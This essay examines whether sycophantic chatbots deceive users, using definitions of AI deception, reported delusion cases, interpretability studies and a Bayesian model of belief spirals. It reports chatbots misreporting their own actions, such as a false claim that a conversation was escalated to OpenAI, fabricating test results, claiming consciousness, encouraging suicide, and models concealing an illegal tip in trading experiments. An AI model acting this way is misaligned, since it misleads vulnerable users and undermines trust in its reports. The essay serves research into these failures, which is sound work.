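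A chatbot can easily meet the third condition, because it does not need to know that Maya's theory is false. If it would have praised the theory whether or not it was true, then its behaviour does not respond to the theory's truth, and in this sense it does not believe the theory. Maya meets the second condition if she writes to the university, because she would not write if she had seen the theory fail.

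The intention condition is harder to apply. Sahbane and colleagues use "agent" for a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A finished chatbot does not retrain itself during a conversation, but its developers shaped its policy beforehand. One could test for intention by training one copy of the model with ratings that reward a user's approval and another with ratings that ignore it, then giving both copies Maya's messages. If only the first copy endorsed her theory, that would be evidence that it did so to win approval. The exchange could then count as deception even though neither party knew the truth.

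The published games can hardly represent somebody like Maya, though. Each game lasts one step, the facts are fixed before play begins, and the researchers hold the target's policy constant while the other agent learns. They acknowledge that the single step and constant policy are simplifications. Their framework could probably represent a longer exchange by using a separate variable for each message, but these experiments do not include one.

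### Definitions based on effects

Other researchers drop intent altogether. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This is functional deception, which depends on the effects of a system's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI researchers used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Reviewers rewarded this behaviour, although the system had no explicit awareness of them.

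Park and colleagues count sycophancy as deception too. They concede that some readers will object that a sycophantic system may not "know" it is producing false beliefs, but reply that all the behaviours they count as deception create connected risks. They also predicted something close to the reported cases, warning that sycophantic chatbots could leave users with persistent false beliefs because people may be less likely to check claims that appeal to them.

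Studies of sycophancy can show that a chatbot misleads people systematically, but one conversation can't. Shapira and colleagues found scores that favour endorsement on some questions. If Maya's chatbot had learned from such scores, her false belief would be part of a pattern rather than a coincidence.

Whether Maya's exchange counts as deception depends on how one reads the definition. In some places Park and colleagues write that a system produces false beliefs "as a means to" another outcome, and in others only that it does so in pursuit of one. The poker bluff fits both versions, because the player can't win the pot unless the others are wrong. But the chatbot's praise would have pleased Maya just as much if the moon really did make dough rise. The chatbot wins her approval by agreeing with her, and the false belief is a by-product when she happens to be wrong. One could fairly answer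 that praise pleases her only because she takes it for an honest assessment, but then the false belief that wins her approval is about the chatbot, not the dough.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also titled *AI Deception*, offer a more formal version, which they base on the study of animal signals. A signaler sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

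1. the receiver's action brings the signaler an actual or potential benefit,
2. the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, and
3. the receiver's belief differs from the signaler's belief.

The benefit can be indirect. Chen and colleagues give continued usage and positive evaluations as examples. Maya's exchange meets the first condition if she keeps chatting. It meets the second because writing to a university makes sense for someone who thinks she has made a discovery.

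The third condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's, so a mistake that both share does not meet it, while a belief that happens to be true can. This makes the condition hard to apply to Maya's chatbot, because it is unclear what the chatbot believes about the moon and dough. In a new chat it would say that the moon has no effect, and if that answer reveals its belief, it misled her. But in the conversation with Maya, with her notebook results and its own praise in the input, the model's most likely next sentence endorses the theory. If that counts as its belief, the two of them agree and the condition fails. On this second reading, an exchange looks less like deception the more completely the user and the chatbot convince each other.

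The scheme does not fix the roles, and Chen and colleagues allow the receiver to be another AI system, so Maya can be the signaler and the chatbot the receiver. Her selective report from the notebook leads the chatbot to a mistaken verdict, and she enjoys the encouragement. But she believes in the pattern she reports, so the third condition fails again.

Chen and colleagues also separate deception from hallucination, in which a model fabricates false or unsupported content. They count a false claim as deceptive if it becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, recurs in similar contexts, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. By these tests, the phrase "lunar fermentation effect" could be an accident the first time. If the model reliably produced impressive names for hopeful users' theories, and did so more often where this won approval, it would be deceiving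 them. The survey lists sycophancy as a form of deception and gives versions of GPT-4o as examples.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition of the group. It counts outputs as deceptive if they systematically "induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients", whether or not anyone benefits. Even hallucinations can be deceptive under this definition. Because it includes the word "maintain", it also covers false beliefs that the user already held.

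Shi and colleagues sort deception by how goal-directed it is. A chatbot that falsely says a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it might lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence, might agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or might be pursuing an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. Shi and colleagues call the first two behavioural deception and the third strategic. To classify an output as strategic, they require evidence that the system has an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. They consider most current sycophancy to be plausibly behavioural. Sycophancy would be strategic if the model agreed because it represented agreement as a way to get good ratings, even if the wording were identical.

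Of these definitions, the taxonomy from Shi and colleagues best describes how the chatbot misleads Maya. It distinguishes fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The chatbot's remark about oceans and wet dough is true but misleading, its reply to the notebook results omits the ordinary batches, and the "lunar fermentation effect" is a fabrication. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. All of them tested fabrication, but only 18% tested omission and three touched on pragmatic distortion. Tests like these would probably catch the chatbot's last reply more easily than its first, which led to the others.

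### Whether misleading the user explains the output

In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) objects to inferring deception from outputs at all. He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to determine whether it will trade on inside information and another to determine whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This output looks deceitful even though the two tosses are independent and neither responds to the user. Shkolnikov therefore reserves "deceit" for an output that misrepresents information the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. He considers Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a particular answer.

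One of his experiments bears on what a chatbot "knew". He told two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text at that point, so no run could contain its own choice. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the text, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

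A later answer can thus sound like a memory of something that never existed. By the time ChatGPT conceded to Brooks that the work was fake, its input contained Gemini's objections, so the concession does not show that it had known this earlier. Evidence from inside the model would be better. Park and colleagues suggest "AI lie detectors", tools that compare a model's output with its internal representation of the truth, could help against sycophancy. Such a tool would help Maya only if the model represented her theory as false while praising it.

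Shkolnikov's most relevant test varies what the recipient already knows. A model playing a trading agent receives an illegal tip, makes a trade, and then has to say whether it had non-public information. In one version the manager already knows about the tip, and in the other she does not. When she did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. Under positive wording it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but under negative wording it was only 8 points and 1 point. Still, the test is direct evidence that the chance to mislead somebody can influence a model's answer.

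The same test would be hard to apply to Maya. If she tells the chatbot that a food scientist has already disproved her theory, its praise will probably stop. But a chatbot that merely agrees with whatever she believes would stop too, because she would no longer seem to believe the theory. The trading experiment avoids this problem by varying what the manager knows without telling the model what she hopes to hear. A better test for Maya would separate what she knows from what she wants. She might say that she knows the theory is wrong but would enjoy some praise for it, or that she doesn't know whether it is wrong and would like the harshest criticism possible.

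### The conditions side by side

The bluff is an easy case of deception because one party knows the truth, the signal runs one way, the receiver did not supply the content, and the benefit depends on the falsehood. In Maya's exchange, signals run both ways and Maya supplied some of the content. The chatbot's benefit is her approval, which does not depend on the theory being false. Whether the chatbot knows the truth depends on what counts as its belief. The table shows which of these features each definition requires.

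| Definition | Party that holds the truth | One-way signal | Receiver who did not supply the content | Benefit that depends on the falsehood | Does Maya's exchange qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional, as quoted by Zhan and colleagues | Required, at least in the deceiver's own view | Separate deceiver and target | Not required | A further goal that the false belief serves | Not on the evidence |
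| Ward's version, as restated by Sahbane and colleagues | Not required: S need only not believe the claim | S must cause T's decision | Not required, though the target contributes nothing in the war game | T's decision must be S's reason for its policy | Possibly, depending on a training comparison |
| Park and colleagues | Not required | Considers only the system's effect on others | Not required | An outcome other than truth, on the looser reading | Yes, on the looser reading, if part of a pattern |
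| Chen and colleagues | The receiver's belief must differ from the signaler's | From signaler to receiver, over one or more turns | Not required | The receiver's action must benefit the signaler | Depends on what counts as the chatbot's belief |
| Shi and colleagues | Not required | From output to recipient | Not required: "maintain" is enough | Not required for behavioural deception | Yes, as behavioural deception, if part of a pattern |
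| Shkolnikov | Required: information the system has | From output to recipient | Not required | Misleading the recipient must help explain the output | Not on the evidence |

The fourth column shows that none of these definitions excludes Maya for helping to make the belief. When she falls outside a definition, it is because the chatbot's beliefs or purposes are uncertain.

### The same conditions in the reported cases

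Single messages in the reported cases often fit the deceiver-target model better than the whole conversation does. ChatGPT told Brooks that its encryption programs had succeeded when they had made little progress, and the poor results were probably in its input. Brooks couldn't read the code and had supplied no part of the false report, so the only conditions for deception still in doubt are intent and benefit. The same is true of ChatGPT's claim that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI, which Shi and colleagues would class as a false claim about the system's own capabilities. But Brooks's larger belief also rested on his own ideas and his friends' enthusiasm.

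Ms. A's conversation is different because ChatGPT told her early on that a "full consciousness download" of her brother was impossible. Both parties therefore had the relevant information, so a definition that requires one party to have the truth and the other to lack it does not fit her conversation. ChatGPT's partly true remarks about "digital resurrection tools" look more like pragmatic distortion.

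Even in the most dangerous exchange in his case, Eugene Torres supplied the content himself by asking whether belief could save him from death. The broad definitions easily cover ChatGPT's false assurance that it could. John Jacquez already had his cosmology when he showed it to ChatGPT, so "maintain" describes ChatGPT's role in that belief better than "induce". But ChatGPT also claimed to be a conscious being called "Amari", which seems to have been a new fabrication about itself.

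In Stein-Erik Soelberg's case, ChatGPT may have either invented the assassination attempts or repeated his own claims about them. Shi and colleagues would classify both as deception, because their categories include messages that sustain a false belief as well as those that start one. This is convenient for a regulator worried about harm, but anyone trying to find out how the belief arose would need to know which happened.

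### What the broad definitions leave out

The taxonomies of AI deception by Park, Chen and Shi and their colleagues all include sycophancy by name, and their definitions can cover much of what ChatGPT told Brooks. The gaps that remain concern the history of the belief.

One gap in Shi and colleagues' categories is that they don't record the user's part in forming a false belief. Suppose another baker, Tom, asks why his dough rises unevenly and never mentions the moon. The chatbot tells him that lunar gravity is responsible, and he believes it. Under these categories, his case and Maya's would both count as a false claim about the world that a chatbot made to a user. But Maya chose the moon and collected the evidence. If she had blamed the neighbour's wifi, the chatbot might well have helped her reach that conclusion instead.

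Shkolnikov's framework comes closest to accounting for the user's contribution. He asks where a deceptive strategy came from, and warns against crediting a model with an objective that the prompt supplied. In his trading scenario, explicitly telling the model to hide its source raised its preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving it only a goal and a motive. In an ordinary chat, the user writes much of the prompt. When Ms. A urged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy", she supplied part of the strategy that then misled her. Shkolnikov's experiments show how much such an instruction can matter, but in them it comes from an experimenter, who is not at risk of believing the result.

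The second gap is the user's effect on the chatbot, which researchers measure mostly for a single reply. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines sycophancy narrowly, as affirming a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct. The experiment asks each question with and without a wrong belief attached, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions that the model gets wrong both times cancel out, so the difference between the two error rates isolates the user's influence. But this design needs a complete false belief at the start, and Maya began with only a half-joking question about the moon. She didn't state her eventual theory until the chatbot had helped to build it. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, people who write about AI-associated delusions often use "sycophancy" for several things, including validating beliefs and elaborating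 them. A test of stated beliefs measures validation but not elaboration, which is how Maya's question became a named discovery.

Definitions of deception partly account for gradually accumulating beliefs. Chen and colleagues define "sustained deception" as a series of signals that gradually shapes the receiver's beliefs and keeps them away from the truth in a way that benefits the signaler. They also grant that simpler functional accounts are less suited to feedback loops and beliefs that change over time. Their definition covers changes in the receiver's beliefs from turn to turn, but not changes in the signaler. It fits a con artist who spends months on a victim well, because he can keep the same aim and adjust only his story. But in a long chat, the chatbot may also become more inclined to endorse the idea.

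These definitions can be correct without covering every part of a case, just as the definition of theft does not mention who left the door open. But the omission matters to researchers who use taxonomies to decide what to test. A benchmark built on these categories could score every one of the chatbot's replies to Maya without showing that her second message depended on the first reply.

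## Attempts to find a deceiver in the chatbot, the developer or the user

A definition of deception can correctly identify a deceiver even if it leaves out what the victim contributed. The reported cases have three possible deceivers: the chatbot, which wrote the false statements; the company that trained it; and the user, who may have deceived himself.

### False claims about the chatbot's own powers

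The clearest evidence against the chatbot comes from the end of Allan Brooks's conversation, after he had stopped believing in his theory. He wanted to report ChatGPT's behaviour so that OpenAI could fix it for other users. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Nolan reports in Fortune that it also claimed repeatedly that several critical flags had been submitted and that the conversation was marked for human review. According to Futurism, when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT told him that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical response inside the system.

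None of this was true. Steven Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found the replies so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained a new ability. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed that it had not and that the chatbot was lying to the user.

These messages fit the deceiver-target model well. A less persistent user might have relied on the false confirmation and never contacted OpenAI. (Brooks did write to the company's support staff, who sent him advice about personalisation settings.)

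The word "lying" also implies that ChatGPT knew the truth, which is less certain. Someone who claims to have posted a letter remembers whether he did, while a chatbot has only its training and the text in front of it. That text presumably contained no trace of a report, so ChatGPT arguably had the information that it hadn't made one. But models are unreliable about their own abilities. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that models sometimes deny abilities they plainly show in other contexts, and leave open whether the models are aware of this. A model could equally claim an ability it lacks because complaints are usually followed by replies like "I have reported this".

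### Evidence that models register a user's error

Research on models' internal workings makes a better case for a deceiver inside the chatbot. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open-weight models. One set of prompts contained a user's right or wrong opinion on a trivia question, and another contained plain true and false statements about different facts. For each set, Pandey ranked the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how differently they responded to the true and false versions. The top-ranked heads for the two sets overlapped by 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

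Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It went from agreeing with 28% of users' false claims to agreeing with 81%, while its accuracy at judging plain statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads had apparently been carrying a signal that the claim was wrong, which made the model less likely to agree. Pandey concludes that when such models agree with a false claim, they "register the error and agree anyway".

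The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. Qwen3-8B was also as accurate without the shared heads as with them, but it scored 50% both times, which is what guessing would produce if half the statements were true. Pandey uses "lying" only for an internal signal that separates true assertions from false ones, and does not claim that the model intends anything.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) focuses on cases in which a model first answers correctly, then retracts its answer after the user mildly disagrees. Ignorance doesn't easily explain the change, because the correct answer is still in the transcript. However, the model could be treating the user's disagreement as evidence that it was wrong.

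How far this applies to a delusional spiral depends on whether the model could have recognised the error. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy, in the strict sense, as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false, and its test set includes only facts that a model judges correctly. Some of what ChatGPT told Brooks might well meet this standard, such as its report that programs had succeeded when they had made little progress. Brooks's opening remark about "a 2D approach to a 4D world" would not, because it is too vague to be true or false.

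Pandey found that when the models agreed with an opinion on a question with no factual answer, they used many of the same attention heads, but the resulting signal was unrelated to the one that marks factual errors. ChatGPT's first praise for Brooks may therefore not have overridden any error signal, because he had not yet said anything definite enough to be wrong.

### What counts as a model's belief

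Even when a claim is plainly false, it is hard to establish that the chatbot believed otherwise. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat a system as having a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. This often works with animals because we know roughly what they want. If a hungry dog digs under one bush, it probably believes that there is food there. But researchers are unsure about a language model's goals as well as its beliefs.

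A chatbot that only writes text also can't reveal what it believes through its actions. If a man praises a bridge but refuses to walk across it, his refusal shows what he thinks of it. A chatbot can only contradict what it wrote by writing something else, and either statement might be what it believes.

A model that supports a user's theory in a long conversation might call it worthless in a fresh session. This shows that the model was hiding its opinion in the long conversation only if it believed the same thing in both sessions, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this.

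In one experiment, the researchers told Google's Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept this identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when faced with convincing counter-evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's training. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When other instructions gave models a dramatic role, such as a secret agent guarding a bunker, they nearly always dropped the role once told they could stop roleplaying. The researchers think that the plain statement "you are Qwen" changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the dramatic scenarios only gave the models a role to play.

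The fresh verdict in Brooks's case is even weaker evidence, because it came from Gemini rather than ChatGPT and answered a neutral question. A better test would put the same question, in the same words, to the same model at several points in his transcript. It would also include a task in which a wrong belief has consequences, such as asking ChatGPT to write banking software that has to resist Brooks's supposed code-breaking method. If ChatGPT praised the method in conversation but used the ordinary encryption it was supposed to defeat, that would be good evidence that ChatGPT had believed the truth all along.

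### How a long conversation changes the answer

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts and evidence, GPT-5's positions shifted in 72.7% of cases.

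Reading had a smaller effect than debate. GPT-5's positions on political questions shifted in 13.5% of cases after it read long texts on the subject, and in 1.7% after it did its own research online. Grok 4 shifted most often after reading, in 27.2% of cases. The debates and the reading used different questions, so the figures are consistent with debate moving a model more than reading does, but don't prove it.

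Geng and colleagues also tested the models' actions by giving them tasks in which the choice of tool implied a stance, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some sympathy with veganism. After the debates, these choices had changed in about 40% of cases for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When one model kept trying to persuade another, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

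If a model's words and actions both change, its belief has changed on the practical view of belief, so it no longer holds a truth that it could be hiding. But the changes in words and actions did not match closely. Claude Sonnet 4's actions shifted more than its words, while GPT-5's actions shifted less than its words. The questions also had no agreed answers, so some of the shifts may have been reasonable responses to good arguments. A model might hold more firmly to the view that an amateur has not broken modern encryption.

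A conversation can also change the character that a model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play up to 275 roles, and compared their internal activity in each role with their activity as the usual assistant. The roles differed mainly in how far they were from the assistant, with reviewers and consultants close to it and bards and ghosts far away. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant's made the model more likely to take on other identities, and pushing harder often gave it a mystical, theatrical style.

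Some conversations moved the models away from the assistant persona without any interference. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature had this effect, while coding and practical questions kept the models near the persona. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it was encouraging thoughts of suicide. Lu and colleagues reduced this behaviour by keeping the model's internal activity within the normal range, which suggests that the drift helped cause the behaviour.

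"Amari", the conscious being that ChatGPT claimed to be in John Jacquez's conversations, seems like a character of this kind, although nobody outside OpenAI can check what was happening inside GPT-4o. An actor who says he is the Prince of Denmark isn't lying, because the audience knows it is watching a play. Jacquez lacked that knowledge, so he was misled whether or not anything behind the character knew the claim was false.

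### Indifference to truth

The chatbot's output may instead be what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The chatbot would then not count as a liar, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measurement. Take a set of statements, and let p be the probability that the model gives to each one when asked about it separately. Let y be 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

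BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average p of the statements the model calls true, μ₀ is the average p of those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it calls true. The quantity r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. It is close to +1 for a sincere speaker and close to −1 for one who systematically says the opposite of what they believe. Both speakers get an index near 0, because their claims depend on their beliefs. An index near 1 means claims and beliefs are almost unrelated.

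Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it calls only the first and last true, because the user likes those two, both averages are 0.5, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it called all four true, the index would be undefined, because there would be no statements called false from which to calculate μ₀.

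The index captures a real difference between flattery and lying, because a flatterer tells listeners what they hope is true, and those hopes are sometimes right.

In the main experiment, two small Llama models acted as shopping assistants. A customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or omitted it. Liang and colleagues compared the models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Before this training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it was absent and 20.9% where the information was missing. After the training, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

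The training did not seem to confuse the model about the facts. Its beliefs, measured with a separate multiple-choice question, changed less than its claims. The researchers describe the model as having become uncommitted to reporting the truth. They also found that training had a greater effect when the information was missing, which is closer to the position of a chatbot whose user has a new theory that nobody has checked.

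The result comes from small models and a reward chosen to favour immediate satisfaction, so the effect may differ in size in commercial chatbots. The multiple-choice question also has the same weakness as a fresh session, because a model's beliefs may differ between answering a quiz and talking to a customer.

Complete indifference to the truth doesn't fit the evidence either. After training, Llama-3-8b still claimed the feature was present more often when it was (97.8%) than when it wasn't. In Pandey's experiment, Gemma-2-2B agreed far more often once it lost the signal that a claim was wrong, so that signal must have had some influence. In both experiments the truth still affected the answer, but the user's approval often outweighed it.

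This behaviour could be a learned habit with no plan behind it. Smith and colleagues compare such habits to a dog whining at the door as if it needed the toilet, then going out to play. The dog may only have learned that whining opens doors. They suggest watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably not thinking about what its owner believes. ChatGPT kept reassuring Brooks through more than 50 requests for a reality check. That looks like habit, but a skilled liar would also have had no reason to stop, because the reassurance kept working.

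Indifference to truth can explain why ChatGPT endorsed Brooks's theory, but not why the theory was about numbers that change over time. A chatbot that is indifferent to truth would have endorsed many other theories just as readily, so an explanation of the theory's subject has to include what Brooks wrote.

### The developer

A company that trains a chatbot has employees with beliefs and plans, and it gains when users come back. Much of the case against OpenAI comes from the GPT-4o update, which the company trained partly on users' approval, released despite testers' doubts and soon withdrew. According to Nolan, Adler adds that OpenAI had tools that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people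 in distress.

Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed on behalf of Brooks, alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" knowing it would cause some users depression and psychosis.

Research on manipulative design offers a more general version of this argument. A dark pattern is a design feature that leads people into choices they did not intend to make. One example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) ask which dark patterns could carry over to chatbots. They started with hundreds of patterns that earlier researchers had documented in other technology and, according to the abstract published by the Social Science Research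 Council, found 37 that apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT or to companion apps such as Replika. This method can show which kinds of manipulation are possible, but not how often they occur or whether a designer intended them.

A developer can also mislead people through a chatbot that has no motives. Zhan and colleagues point out that designers can set up the context of a conversation to exploit users' mental shortcuts. The chatbot then only carries out the designer's goal.

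Whether the developer is a deceiver depends on whether its plan needs users to believe something false. A fraudster might use software to send a thousand people different invented stories about a relative in trouble. He may never read the messages, but each one earns him money only if its recipient believes it, so he intends those false beliefs without knowing what they are. So the developer's ignorance of Brooks's theory does not by itself rule out deception.

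But a company that profits from agreement does not depend on falsehood in the same way. As with Maya's chatbot, the praise would have worked just as well if Brooks's theory had been sound. Most amateur breakthroughs are mistaken, so a company that rewards praise for them can predict many false beliefs. That may be a good reason to blame the company, but it does not show that the company rewards praise in order to cause those beliefs.

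On the public evidence, OpenAI's conduct looks more like carelessness than deception. If the company had wanted its users to hold false beliefs, it would have had little reason to withdraw an update that encouraged them, except perhaps to protect its reputation. Internal documents produced in the lawsuit could change this conclusion if they showed that employees had recognised the delusions and kept the chatbot's behaviour for the sake of engagement.

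A developer can more easily deceive people about the chatbot itself. A company that advertised its product as a reliable judge of scientific discoveries, knowing that it was not, would be deceiving users in the ordinary sense. Such a belief could do a lot of damage. Jacquez trusted ChatGPT over his family because he thought it had so much data behind it. But believing in ChatGPT's authority was different from believing in the cosmology, which he had brought to the conversation himself.

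### The user

In self-deception, taken literally, the deceiver and the target are the same person, who has to know the truth in order to hide it from himself. A milder version requires only that a wish distorts how someone seeks and weighs evidence. A man who hopes a lump is harmless might read only reassuring websites without ever deciding to fool himself.

Of the reported cases, Ms. A's comes closest to this. She kept pressing ChatGPT when it resisted, and her later remark that GPT-5 was harder to manipulate suggests she had some idea she was steering the older model. But her illness and lack of sleep could explain why she believed the replies, regardless of what she wanted to be true.

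Brooks is a poor example of self-deception. His hopes probably influenced him at times, as when he opened with a leading question to Gemini. But he kept looking for reality checks and expert opinions, which people protecting a belief from the facts usually avoid. He also relied on false test results, and someone who trusts a false lab report has not deceived himself.

The media scholar Simone Natale describes a less dramatic kind of participation, which he calls banal deception. In his account, deception is built into the ordinary working of a technology, and users "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception". *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots. A chatbot displays typing dots and sympathetic phrases, and users fill in the rest from their experience of talking to people. They treat its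 performance as human to keep the conversation flowing, which makes the performance more convincing. A user who thanks ChatGPT may know that it is a machine but still find it easier to talk to as if it were a person.

Banal deception explains part of what happened in the reported cases. People usually believe what others tell them unless something seems suspicious, and a friendly chatbot that never hesitates gives them little cause for suspicion. But hundreds of millions of people have much the same experience without coming to believe, for example, that they are prophets. The concept explains why users are open to what a chatbot tells them, but it explains little about how one user and one chatbot arrive at a particular false belief.

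It also invites the objection that it blames victims. Narwane and colleagues grant that it may seem "harsh to imply that users are complicit in their own manipulation". The problem is plain in one of their own examples, the lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT. They acknowledge that children are less able to resist this kind of influence and to control their own actions.

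They reply that users who recognise their own contribution may be able to withdraw it. They suggest public education, tools that add friction to a conversation, and audits that follow interactions over a long period instead of examining single screenshots. They don't propose that users should be solely responsible. Ordinary users seem to divide responsibility in a similar way. In a survey and interviews by Zhan and colleagues, participants held ChatGPT's developers and the platforms that host it responsible for its misleading answers, and users to a lesser extent.

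The reply is reasonable, but the word "complicit" suggests wrongdoing, which makes the reply harder to accept. Someone who lets in a burglar disguised as a gas inspector contributes to the burglary, but we don't usually call her an accomplice. We can say that Brooks contributed to his false belief in the same causal sense without deciding whether he did anything wrong.

The practical side of the reply also works better early in a conversation than late. Someone who has just received an extravagant compliment from a chatbot can close the window and ask a friend. Brooks already had the awareness that education tries to teach, but he took most of his doubts to ChatGPT. A person in a manic episode may not be able to step back at all. Audits and built-in friction are more promising for these users because they don't depend on the user noticing the problem.

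### Which parts are ordinary deception

In several parts of these cases, an identifiable source did mislead someone. ChatGPT gave Brooks false reports, claimed to be conscious and assured Eugene Torres that belief could keep him alive. Whether these statements were lies depends on what the model believed, but they misled the user as a person's false statements would. A company could test for them and reduce them one by one. A developer that knowingly exaggerates what its chatbot can judge is also deceiving people.

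These parts can be decisive. Without the false test results, Brooks might never have concluded that the world's encryption was in danger, and he would have had no reason to write to the National Security Agency.

The theory those results seemed to confirm is harder to attribute to a deceiver. OpenAI did not know about it and had nothing to gain from its being false. ChatGPT would have given another user a different theory. Brooks had only made a casual remark about mathematics, and he often doubted the theory that followed. The theory grew as he asked questions and ChatGPT answered them. Each answer gave him more reason to continue and added more praise to the conversation, which ChatGPT then used as input for its next answer.

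## How agreement alone can produce conviction: a formal model

In February 2026, Chandra and colleagues published a mathematical model that reduces a loop like the one between Allan Brooks and ChatGPT to one user, one chatbot and one question with two possible answers. The chatbot is not designed to promote either answer, and the user reasons without error from what she reads. In the simulations, she still often becomes almost certain of the wrong answer.

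### One round of conversation

In this example, the user is Maya, the invented baker, and the question is whether the moon affects her dough. It does not, but Maya starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it does. Each round has four steps.

1. Maya states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the moon matters, she says "yes" 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot gathers some data, such as other bakers' records. Each record is weak evidence, which favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
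3. The chatbot chooses what to report. If it is impartial, it picks a record at random. If it is sycophantic, it picks whatever best supports the opinion Maya has just stated, and in the basic version of the model it can make a record up.
4. Maya revises her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The number π is the share of replies in which the chatbot is sycophantic. At π = 0 it is always impartial, and at π = 1 it always supports what the user said.

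The chatbot never tries to persuade Maya that the answer is "yes". If she said "no" in the next round, it would look for a record that supported "no".

Maya's only mistake is to assume that every report is impartial, which makes her what Chandra and colleagues call a naive user. She doesn't want the theory to be true, and she gives each report the weight it would deserve if it were impartial.

### How the odds build up

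The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Under Bayes' rule, each report multiplies the odds by the probability of that report if "yes" is true, divided by its probability if "no" is true. A report that favours "yes" therefore multiplies Maya's odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and a report that favours "no" divides them by 1.5. Opposite reports cancel out, so only the difference between the number of "yes" reports and the number of "no" reports matters.

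| Net reports for "yes" | Odds | Maya's belief in "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

Twelve net confirmations are enough to take her from undecided to more than 99% sure, although each one is weak.

Maya's belief also affects which reports she gets. In the first round she is equally likely to say "yes" or "no". If she says "yes" and the chatbot confirms it, her belief rises to 60%, and so does her chance of saying "yes" again. If she does and the chatbot confirms it again, that chance rises to 69%. If the chatbot always confirms what she says, her belief in the moon rises every round in about 9% of conversations, reaching 99% after twelve rounds. In most conversations her belief changes direction at least once, but the further it moves from 50%, the less likely it is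 to turn back.

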